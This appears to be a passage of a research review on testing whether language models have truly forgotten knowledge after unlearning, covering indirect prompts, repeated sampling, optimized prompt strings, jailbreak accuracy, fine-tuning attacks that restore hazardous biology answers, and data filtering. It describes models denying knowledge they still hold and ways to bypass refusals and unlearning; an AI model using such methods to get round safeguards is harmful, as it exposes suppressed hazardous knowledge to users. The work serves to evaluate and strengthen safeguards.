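Instructing the model to act as if it had forgotten didn't change its weights, so all the knowledge was still there. Yet this instruction produced a lower score on direct questions than any method meant to remove knowledge. A model can therefore appear to have forgotten almost everything when asked directly, even if nothing was removed.

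"I don't know" training had a similar weakness. It cut the score on direct questions from 76 to 13, but the model could still fill in most of the blanks. The training examples were all questions, and the model seems to have learned to deny knowledge specifically in that format. It was still replying to a user's request when it filled in a blank, so the suppression appears to depend on the form of the request. The same training barely changed the answers of Phi-3, a smaller model, in any format.

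The nine kinds of indirect question offer a rough test of whether a denial is persona-bound. If the denial is specific to the Assistant character, role play should recover more knowledge than a synonym does, because a synonym doesn't change who is speaking. Jin and colleagues identify four kinds as effective: instructions before the question, encouraging words after it, multiple choice, and asking for the name. Role play, synonyms and translation are not among them. The Assistant still speaks as itself in all four, so the results are no evidence that the denials were persona-bound.

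This is weak evidence against a refusal tied to the persona, though, because the role play was mild. When the Assistant is asked to answer as a historian, it still takes its own turn in the conversation, and telling Dietz and colleagues' model that its personality had changed didn't make it confess. The successful techniques also have simpler explanations. Multiple choice shows the model the answer and lets it guess. A question that asks for the name doesn't contain it, so it may not trigger a denial that training has attached to the name.

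Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) also used these formats in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, to test a method that makes a model's internal representation of a famous person resemble that of an unknown person. They report that the method reduced correct answers about the famous person with little damage to other knowledge, while gradient ascent and NPO left the internal representation of that person largely intact.

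Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, used more kinds of indirect questions. Some replaced the person's name with an alias, a description or a relationship. Others were in different languages or led up to the subject over several turns. Their method finds a pattern in the model's internal state that is characteristic of one person, weakens it, and then trains the model to make the effect permanent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the recovery rate fell from 63.9% to 20.2%. Some recovery remained for questions asked in other languages, over several turns or with insistent instructions.

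Results for other methods make these figures harder to interpret. Models treated with three of the four alternatives had higher recovery rates than the original model, including 74.6% for SimNPO. Unlearning can't have taught them more about the person, so the rate probably also reflects how readily a model talks about the subject. Without a retrained model for comparison, the study can't show how many of the remaining 20% a model could infer from clues in the questions. It also has no role-play questions, so it can't separate refusal tied to a persona from other kinds of suppression.

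### Asking the same question many times

Mahmood and colleagues also found signs of knowledge that a single reply wouldn't reveal. After they applied their method to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 3.3% of its replies included the person's name. But words associated with the person were 11 times as probable at the start of a reply as before unlearning. These words may not form a correct statement, but their higher probability shows that a model that rarely mentions a subject can still be unusually close to mentioning it.

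Leak@k, a measure introduced in 2025, allows for the variation between replies by scoring a model on the most revealing of k sampled answers. If a fact has probability p of appearing in each answer, and the samples are independent, the probability that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model states a fact in 2% of samples, a tester who asks once will miss it 98% of the time, but one who takes 100 samples has about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Repeated sampling differs from pressing the model on whether it is sure it doesn't know, because each sample starts over from the same question.

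The formula applies to one fact at a time, so using an average can be misleading. Suppose half of the forgotten facts have a 4% chance of appearing in each sample and the other half have none. The average is again 2%, but 100 samples per fact would reveal only about 49% of the facts, and more samples would never reveal the half that have no chance of appearing.

If a fact doesn't appear in 100 samples, the tester can be 95% confident only that its chance of appearing is below about 3% per sample. A chance that small may be acceptable for a single user, but a popular chatbot can receive the same question thousands of times, so some users could still see the fact.

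Repeated sampling keeps the Assistant as the speaker, so a recovery is evidence that the fact wasn't removed, but it doesn't show whether another character would have revealed it more readily. The recovery may even involve a hidden change of character, if the model writes the ignorant Bob in most samples and the knowledgeable Alice in a few. Repetition also gives a model more chances to guess. A retrained model with a 2% chance of guessing an author's birthplace would name it at least once in 100 samples about 87% of the time, so the tester has to give it and the model being tested the same number of tries.

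## When a recovered answer is not evidence of hidden knowledge

A model can give the right answer without having a hidden memory of the fact. It may have guessed, the prompt may have given the answer away, or the model may have worked it out from related facts that its developers wanted it to keep. A model writing as a character who ought to know the answer may also invent one that happens to be right.

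### Correcting for guesses

Testers can estimate how much of a multiple-choice score is luck. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among m options for the rest. Its expected score is p = k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

For example, if an unlearned model writing as a historian picks the right one of four options 40% of the time, then k = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, so it appears to know a fifth of the answers and guess the rest. A score below chance makes k negative, which suggests that the model isn't guessing evenly.

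A model may guess unevenly even when it has no hidden knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, so they are close to the retrained models that most studies lack. The model trained with the stronger of two filters still scored 39.9% on the biology part of WMDP. A formula that assumes even guessing would credit it with knowing a fifth of the answers, although it had little chance to learn them.

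Flaws in the questions explain part of the filtered model's score. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other models that saw the options but not the questions got between 50% and 55% right. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, and the filtered model scored 34.7% on the rest. The filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each answer without seeing the other options.

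A better correction replaces 1/m with g, the score of a model that never learned the material:

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 52.8%. The ordinary formula gives an estimate that it knew 37% of the answers, but the estimate falls to 21% when g is the filtered model's score. Using a filtered model's score also works for open questions, which have no fixed number of options. The honest-persona study by Dietz and colleagues needed a similar baseline, because ordinary Llama flagged 46.1% of the affected answers from visible cues alone.

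### Whether a prompt can contain the answers

Some researchers test unlearned models by searching automatically for a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that raises the model's score when placed before each question. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a string may give the model answers instead of uncovering what it knows. Its main example is an earlier study by Łucki and colleagues, in which a 100-token string raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on WMDP biology.

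Feng and colleagues compared the information in the answers with the information that the string could hold, both measured in bits:

- Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The test has just under 1,300 questions, so 55% of the answers take about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.
- The model's vocabulary has nearly 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, and 100 tokens can carry about 1,500.

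The string therefore has room for the answers. The estimate of the space they need is too high, because guessing alone scores 25%. By the first formula above, a model needs only 40% of the answers to score 55%. Storing those answers takes 1,040 bits, and the most efficient code possible could reach the same score with about 380.

But a string with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. Any 100 tokens from the same vocabulary have the same capacity. For the string to work as an answer key, the search would need access to the answers, and the model would have to decode the right one for each question. Łucki and colleagues' search used fewer than ten questions, whose correct options amount to less than 20 bits. It also favored strings that brought the unlearned model's internal state closer to the original model's. The original model knew many of the answers, but the search compared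 the two models only on those few questions, so it is hard to see how the string could have picked up hundreds of other answers this way. More likely, it partly reversed what unlearning had done to the model's internal state, in which case the recovered knowledge was real.

In an experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had largely memorized the answers. They used this copy and seven of the questions to search for a string, then put the string before each question they gave the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 180 more correct answers. This model had not undergone unlearning, so the string can't have reversed it. Feng and colleagues conclude that an optimized prompt can inject knowledge of the answers.

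This time the search could draw on all the answers, because the copy had memorized them. But it still used only seven questions, and the string may have improved the model's test-taking without giving it any answers. A preference for long options would have been enough to reach 46%. The original model may also have known more biology than its first score suggested.

Training a second copy on deliberately wrong answers would help decide between these explanations. If a string found with that copy pushed the original model towards the same wrong options, the string must be carrying answers. Even without this control, the experiment shows that a prompt found by computer search can raise a score by 14 points in a model that has not undergone unlearning. A similar rise in an unlearned model is therefore weak evidence that it had that much hidden knowledge.

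### The answer format

Feng and colleagues found that the answer format can also affect whether a model appears to have hidden knowledge. With an optimized string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they took the option letter it rated most likely, but 26.3% when they used the text of the answer. The paper describes the second measure as free writing in one place and as a comparison of the four answers' probabilities in another. A score of 26.3% could be a substantial recovery in free writing, but it is barely above the 25% expected by chance in a comparison of four answers.

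In another experiment, researchers searched for the shortest addition to each question that made a model answer correctly, and counted a success if the addition was short enough. They compared the original Zephyr with versions altered by two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. Both methods looked only slightly effective when the right letter had to rank above the other three letters, but very effective when it had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate, but NPO raised it above the original model's.

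Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing unlearned models. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest that testers state a budget for how much their method could add. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, so testers should report results for several answer formats.

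### How much a role-play frame can add

A role-play frame, such as a document in which a historian answers questions, may also run to 100 tokens or more, so it could hold as much information as an optimized string of the same length. But the frame can't contain the answers if its writer hasn't seen them and doesn't hint at the facts.

Testers often write many frames, score each one against the correct answers, and keep the best, so their choice depends on those answers. Choosing one of 100 frames adds at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, enough to specify about three four-option answers. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) proves a more general result. When researchers report one result chosen from many, the resulting bias is limited by how much information about random error went into the choice.

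Suppose a model knows none of the answers to 1,300 four-option questions and guesses at random under every frame. The average frame would score 25% and the best of 100 about 28%, so a score of 55% would be far too high to explain by picking the best frame. But with only 20 questions, the best of 100 frames would get about half right by luck. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the frame on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, as Casademunt and colleagues did.

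A few bits of information can raise a score substantially if the answers share a pattern. A frame that leads a model to prefer long options contains no answers but could raise its WMDP score to 46%. A frame about a censored AI implies that the official account is false, which may be enough to answer many yes-or-no questions correctly, though not to supply names and dates.

A Western model wrote some of the data that Casademunt and colleagues used for training, so the training could in principle have added facts to the censored models. But data that the censored models wrote themselves generally worked better, so the researchers don't think the facts came from the Western model.

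### Facts the model can work out

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives an example of a fact that a model could infer after unlearning. Training had made a model much less certain that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the ownership of Brookfield Place. A second language model inferred the supposedly forgotten fact from these links. The links make the fact a good guess but don't prove it, since a property company can own buildings by many architects.

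A retrained model that had learned the same related facts could make this guess too, so the answer is consistent with removal as this report defines it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses a stricter standard called deep unlearning, under which nobody should be able to infer the fact from what the model keeps. That standard is more useful for deciding what users could still find out, while comparison with a retrained model is better for deciding whether a recovered answer came from a memory that unlearning missed.

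*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that for five unlearning methods, questions requiring several steps recovered more than direct questions did in most of the models tested. It concludes that unlearning mainly blocks direct retrieval and leaves deeper relations between facts intact. But questions with several steps can also be easier to guess. If an invented author has a Spanish name, a model that has never heard of her may still correctly guess which language people speak in her birthplace, without knowing the town. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions of a model retrained without the unlearned data.

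Even facts about invented people can be predictable. Feng and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 fictional authors, ten for each. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on between 100 and 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set improved significantly. Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains accidental patterns that carry over from some authors to others. Brief training on the kept authors could therefore improve a model's answers about the forgotten ones, even if the model retained no memory of them.

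The improvement may have other causes. Practice with the format may have helped, and the conclusion holds only if all ten questions about each author stayed on the same side of the split between training and testing. But Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found similar evidence with a different method. They measured the loss of a Phi-1.5 model that had learned about 90% of the authors and never seen the rest. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answers, so a lower loss means that an answer was easier to predict. The loss was between about 0.5 and 2 for the unseen authors, compared with about 8 for other unfamiliar questions and answers. A correct answer about a forgotten TOFU author is therefore weaker evidence of memory than it seems.

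Yang and Yeung also propose a way to estimate, without retraining a model, how predictable a fact is. The tester gives the relevant kept facts to a version of the model from before it learned the material, and measures how well it then predicts the answer. In experiments with invented facts that were deducible to varying degrees, this estimate ranked the facts almost exactly as retrained models did (rank correlation 0.97). The method requires the tester to know which kept facts are relevant.

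### Characters who ought to know

When a historian in a document answers a question about an author's birthplace, the natural continuation is the name of a town. A model will often supply one whether or not it has the fact. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured how accurate answers are once someone has got past a refusal. They trained or instructed models to refuse biology or mathematics questions with known answers, then bypassed the refusals in eight ways. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as the share of the original accuracy lost, counting only questions that the model answered:

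tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / original accuracy

Bypassing a model's refusal training can make its answers less accurate. The relative loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, where a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss, and the largest losses were in mathematics. Methods that got answers equally often could differ greatly in accuracy. Directly undoing the refusal training reduced accuracy only slightly, so the models had kept their abilities and the bypass itself was causing many of the errors. Neither a wrong answer nor a fluent one after a bypass is therefore enough to show whether the model has the knowledge.

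Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 bypass methods on five Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Across the models, accuracy fell by 12.0% on the questions that depended most on recall and by 21.8% on those that needed the most reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had not found smaller losses in larger Llama 3.1 models. Many of the methods Zhu and colleagues tested disguised the question, and the more capable Claude models were better at reading the disguised versions.

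These results suggest that a bypass leaves a strong model's recall largely intact, but they reveal less about whether the model invents answers. Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, so they measured how much a bypass impairs a model, not how reliable the model is on subjects that training has suppressed. Their questions were also all multiple choice, so the model could not make up its own answer.

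Open-ended answers give a model more room to make things up. Qwen3-VL-8B stated more true facts when Casademunt and colleagues wrote the opening of the Assistant's reply, but it also made more false statements. The documents with the unbiased AI often contained falsehoods too, though usually as examples of what the censored AI would say. A tester therefore has to check both whether each statement is true and which character made it.

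A tester can measure how often the historian character invents answers by asking it about made-up authors. If it names birthplaces for them as readily as for real but forgotten authors, then giving an answer is not evidence of memory. Only its accuracy on the real authors can be.

### A controlled test of persona-bound refusal

A researcher could control for all these errors by teaching a model about 200 invented authors. She assigns each author a birthplace at random from a long list of towns, so that the model can't infer it from anything else about the author. She teaches the model all 200 birthplaces, repeating each equally often, then trains the Assistant to deny knowing 100 of them. For comparison, she uses a retrained model that learns only the other 100. Yang and Yeung built their comparison models in much the same way, by repeating the original training without the forget set.

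She then puts each question into two copies of a plain document that differ only in the speaker's name, which is the Assistant in one and a biographer in the other. The document contains no facts about the authors, and she chooses its wording using a separate set of authors. She also avoids question wordings from the unlearning data. Yang and Yeung found that models could seem to have adequately forgotten answers when questions were worded as in training, yet still give those answers much higher probability than never-learned ones when the wording was new.

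The following numbers are invented to show how to read the results. "Answered" means that the speaker named a town.

| Model and facts | Assistant answered | Assistant correct | Biographer answered | Biographer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, forgotten facts | 10% | 4% | 95% | 52% |
| Unlearned model, kept facts | 97% | 80% | 98% | 76% |
| Retrained model, forgotten facts | 45% | 3% | 95% | 6% |
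| Retrained model, kept facts | 97% | 81% | 98% | 77% |

The unlearned model gives 4% of the forgotten birthplaces as the Assistant and 52% as the biographer. The retrained model gives only 6% as the biographer, so guessing and inference can't explain the difference. The biographer does no better than the Assistant on kept facts, so changing the speaker probably doesn't improve the model's answers in general. These results would be good evidence of persona-bound refusal.

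Changing the speaker to a biographer makes the retrained model invent more answers. The share of questions it answers rises from 45% to 95%, but its correct answers rise only from 3% to 6%. The town it names is almost always wrong. A tester who counted any answer that replaced a denial as a recovery would wrongly conclude that this model had hidden knowledge.

The kept facts also help estimate how much knowledge survived. The biographer states only 76% of the facts that nobody tried to suppress, so 76% is a better ceiling than 100%. The biographer states 52% of the forgotten facts, and a retrained model gets 6% right. Subtracting that 6% from both of the biographer's rates gives (0.52 − 0.06) / (0.76 − 0.06), or about 0.66. Assuming that the model had learned both groups equally well, the biographer can reach roughly two thirds of the forgotten facts that it could have reached without unlearning.

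Other results would lead to different conclusions. If the unlearned biographer scored 6%, the facts might be gone, or a block might apply to both speakers. If both the unlearned and the retrained biographer scored 52%, something in the questions or the kept facts would be revealing the answers. If the Assistant scored 52% in this document, the researcher would have no denial to explain, perhaps because the model didn't treat this "Assistant" as the character it had learned to play in chats.

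With 100 forgotten facts, the 46-point gap between the two biographers has a margin of error of about 11 points. With ten facts, the margin would be about 34 points. Retraining the comparison model also adds variation. When Yang and Yeung built the same comparison model several times, the loss on a tenth of the facts typically differed by more than 0.93, a factor of 2.5 in probability. In the least consistent family of models, that threshold was 2.92, a factor of almost 19. The researcher should therefore retrain the comparison model more than once.

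If she can't retrain it at all, she can compare the forgotten facts with similar facts that she never taught the model. Yang and Yeung tried a version of this with random invented facts in 45 combinations of model and training run. In all 45, their check correctly rejected the model that still had the facts, and in 44 it accepted the retrained model. But on TOFU it rejected every unlearned model they tried, because answers about the forgotten authors were much easier to predict than answers to new questions.

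## Evidence from retraining and from inside the model

A tester who only asks questions can't distinguish missing knowledge from a block that covers every character, language and wording they try. With access to the weights, the tester can get evidence without having to find the right question, either by training the model a little further and seeing whether it can state the lost facts again, or by examining its internal state for a fact it denies knowing.

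### Training on some facts to test others

Suppose a model knew the birth years of 200 people but gives none of them after unlearning. A tester retrains it on 100 of the years and then asks for the other 100. One person's birth year can't be inferred from another's, so if the model now gives the second hundred correctly, it must still have had them stored. The retraining only weakened a tendency to withhold the years, which unlearning had created for the whole group.

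Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of information. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of a model that has learned it, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the model had learned that date, the weights after unlearning should be the same apart from random variation.

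Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn several collections of facts, including the dates of 20th-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They then trained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Their measure was

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

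For knowledge from pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. This covers versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived because it counts lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge did survive. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, and subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would reduce the rate to about 83%.

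Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, showed how little training this can take. Using Zephyr-7B and the biology part of WMDP, they compared two unlearning methods with training the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. They counted the option letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not hide a correct choice.

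| Accuracy on hazardous-biology questions | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of these treatments | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After the treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After training on 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After training on 10 samples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Feng and colleagues later attributed the 62.4% to five samples from the retain set, the material the model was meant to keep, but those samples came from the forget set. The correction hardly weakens the result, because ten samples from the retain set worked almost as well. RMU was also easier to undo than the refusal training, although RMU is meant to remove knowledge.

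Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, kept the tested answers out of the retraining text. They trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts without any sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before retraining and, correctly, "Hermione Granger" afterwards. In a similar test with TOFU, a model recovered the title of an invented author's book, *Le Petit Sultan*, after retraining on questions about another of the author's books.

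This worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often when Hu and colleagues continued the unlearning for longer. The decline could mean that heavier unlearning removed more knowledge, or that it damaged the model's ability to answer. Longer retraining did not always help, and in the TOFU test, success fell after 40 steps.

### Whether retraining restores or teaches

A recovered fact is evidence of memory only if the retraining didn't supply it. Feng and colleagues found that questions about some TOFU authors improve answers about others, which is a reason to doubt some of these tests. Deeb and Roger checked for this problem by taking a model that had never learned a list of randomly generated names and birth years and training it on part of the list. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, where guessing would give 25% and the margin of error was about 5.5 points, so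 the training had taught it almost nothing about the facts in the test.

It is also hard to see how Łucki and colleagues' ten retain-set samples could have taught the model the answers. Accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points to 61.6%, a gain of about 400 questions, and ten samples that exclude the hazardous material can't contain that many answers. The samples might have improved the model's test-taking, but always choosing the longest option would give only 46%.

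The answer format affects how much accuracy retraining appears to recover, as it does with optimized prompts. Feng and colleagues found that retrained models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by option letter, but less so when scored by the answer's text, particularly after NPO. Retraining also usually needed fewer samples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data.

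One of Deeb and Roger's results looks more like real removal. They fine-tuned a model on the random birth years and then made it unlearn them, and two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that had never seen those years would get about 31% on this measure, so very little had come back.

Another experiment by Deeb and Roger shows that retraining can recover birth years that are still in the model. They stored birth years in the first half of the model's layers, then allowed unlearning to change only the second half. The facts were still in the first half, but accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining brought it back to 83%. This makes the test's failure in the first experiment better evidence that the information was mostly gone. Facts that a model learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than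 facts from pre-training. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, in which the model usually learns the facts just before unlearning, make methods look more thorough than they would be on knowledge about real people.

If retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts doesn't bring back the others, those others may still be in the model, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Unlearning could have blocked each fact in a different part of the model, so unblocking some would leave the rest blocked. If the other facts do return, the test doesn't show whether they were suppressed only when the model wrote as the Assistant or in everything it wrote, because retraining could undo either kind of suppression.

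### A method designed to survive retraining

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) offers an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to undo. Most features of a text about viruses, such as common English words and general biological terms, also appear in other texts. Much of what older unlearning methods change lies in these shared features. That damages the model's other abilities, and further training on similar text changes the same features back.

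The researchers measured this overlap in Llama 3.1 8B by breaking each change to the weights into directions and ranking them by how much the forget set varied along each. Among the directions they analyzed, the top 50 accounted for 34% of the change made by retraining and 33–41% of the change made by older methods. RepSelect weakens these directions before it changes the weights, which reduced their share of its change to about 6%.

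RepSelect was tested on three models and five collections of material, including hazardous biology, facts about real people, and habits such as flattery. The examples used for retraining never appeared in the test, which measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers remained below the original model's after retraining. This drop was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods, with a median of 10 times. For hazardous biology in Llama, retraining raised the average probability of each piece of the answer only from 0.017 to 0.033. An attack designed with knowledge of how RepSelect works recovered less than ordinary retraining did.

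The ratios need careful interpretation because every method had to stop once it had disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, NPO and RMU hardly changed Llama's answers about hazardous biology, so there was little forgetting for retraining to undo. Dividing by such a small drop produces a large ratio. The comparison is also with the original model, not one that never learned the material. RepSelect is clearly harder to reverse than its predecessors, but these results don't show whether it removed the knowledge completely or only blocked it well enough to withstand retraining on a few hundred texts.

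### Models that never saw the material

*Deep Ignorance* compares how retraining affects filtered models, which never had the hazardous knowledge, and models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. After training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protected models quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, because they had no stored knowledge for the training to restore.

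The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject directly. The models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text, over ten times as much as protections added after training could withstand. They don't consider this a large amount of computing, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce.

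The filtered models answered hazardous-biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts it is given. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, identifies the computation required as filtering's main limitation. Running the filter took less than 1% of the training computation in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of the computation goes into training a new model from scratch, which filtering requires, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

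Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and lost no noticeable ability elsewhere.

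Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during training. They filtered out medical documents, and every 50 steps they used some of those documents to make medical text harder for the model to predict. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Treatment | 113 million parameters | 521 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
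|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

Compared with document filtering, suppression during training increased the retraining needed to recover the knowledge about 20-fold in the largest model, while adding RMU afterwards increased it by about half. The advantage grew with model size, but even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

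Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens of retraining, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million, but the two studies measured recovery differently. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to specialized questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which also depends on their vocabulary and style. A model can catch up on this second measure without learning most of the missing facts.

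The 20-fold difference also shows why slow relearning is poor evidence of removal. Both models had lost the same documents, yet one took far longer to learn the subject. Training can make a model resist learning something, in principle even while the model still stores the facts. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had been treated with a method meant to make retraining difficult. After trying a wide range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model. Testing independent facts is therefore more informative than timing relearning.

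### Reading a fact that the reply denies

Researchers can sometimes detect a fact in a model's internal state without retraining the model. After its last layer, a model turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply that same step to the internal state at an earlier layer to see which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped there. They can also use a probe, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with their historical characters.

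Cywiński and colleagues examined intermediate predictions from their model that had learned the user's gender. In one example, the predictions strongly favored words associated with women, while the model's reply denied knowing the gender. They chose this example for its clarity, and some other predictions included words for both genders.

The control is more convincing than the example. On ordinary questions, readings from the trained model's internal state helped an auditor guess the gender, but similar readings from the model before training did not. So the signal must have come from the secret, not from the question or the reading method. A probe needs a similar control, because it can learn to work out an answer from the question instead of detecting that the model knows it.

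The way researchers train a secret into a model can make it unusually easy to read from the model's internal states. In an earlier version of the study, the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations. As a result, the models' internal states were always biased towards the secret, and reading it from them worked unrealistically well on the word model. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat. Methods that succeed on an artificially trained model may therefore not work on knowledge that a model picked up from millions of documents.

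Readings of the model's internal state were less useful when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can recognize that a question calls for a refusal and refuse without recalling the answer. The fact is then still in the weights but absent from the internal state during that reply. A tester is more likely to detect the fact during a task that requires it, such as giving advice that depends on the user's gender.

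Łucki and colleagues found a clear case in which a model still had knowledge that its intermediate predictions didn't reveal. Before unlearning, predictions from the best layer answered 66.2% of the biology questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU, the best layer's score was 31.8%, not far above chance. But when they canceled patterns that unlearning had introduced into the internal state, the model scored 64.7%. The correction didn't change the weights and was the same for every question, so it couldn't have supplied hundreds of different answers. RMU had disrupted the model's use of its knowledge early enough that the intermediate predictions barely reflected it.

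Readings from inside a model can also distinguish models whose replies look alike. After Mahmood and colleagues applied unlearning to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rarely named the forgotten person but gave associated words a much higher probability than before. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also rarely named the person, doing so in 0.5% of replies, but the probability of the associated words had fallen to 3.5% of its original level. This measure uses the model's output probabilities over the first ten steps, so it reveals only slightly more than the reply itself. Mahmood and colleagues treat a low value as a sign that the knowledge has weakened, not as proof that it can't return.

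### Signals for known and unknown subjects

Internal activations can also show whether a model recognizes a subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Gemma 2 models that were active for films, cities, songs and athletes the models knew about, and others that were active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made the chat model decline to answer questions about subjects it knew, while strengthening those for known names made it invent facts about subjects it didn't know. The researchers had found these features in the pre-trained model, which suggests that post-training links the Assistant's refusals to a recognition mechanism that already exists.

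*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appears to decline to answer by default, and features for known names switch this default off. This can go wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write.

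These findings suggest that "I don't know" often reflects whether a name seems familiar, which is only indirectly related to whether the model has stored a given fact. Training could produce a denial by making a well-known name seem unfamiliar while leaving the facts in place. The Assistant would then behave like Bob in the Olympics example, with no sign that it was withholding anything. Yamashita and colleagues' method acts on much the same signal by making a famous person's representation resemble an unknown person's. After such training, a measurement showing that the name is unfamiliar to the model is weak evidence that the facts are gone.

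If features for known names stay active while the Assistant denies knowledge, the model still recognizes the subject, but it may have lost the fact in question. A model can recognize a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and these models learned to do so better than an unfiltered model did, even though they knew far less medicine.

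## Judging claims that a model has forgotten or never knew something

A developer that calls a model safe on some subject may mean that the deployed assistant declines to discuss it, that training made the model unlearn it, that the model never trained on it, or that the model still couldn't do the task after testers removed its refusals. If any of these claims is true, a user in an ordinary chat should get no useful answer. But the claims need different evidence, and some of them stop being true once anyone can download the weights.

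| Claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant declines | Many attempts on the deployed product, with varied wordings and repeated samples | The product gives the answer | Fails, because users can drop the filters and train away the refusals |
| The model unlearned it | Comparison with a retrained model through many access routes, and retraining on some facts to test others | One sound recovery through any route | Holds only if the knowledge is gone |
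| The model never trained on it | Records of the training data, including an estimate of what the filter missed | The material turns up in the data, or the model states details it couldn't have guessed or inferred | Holds until someone teaches the model the subject |
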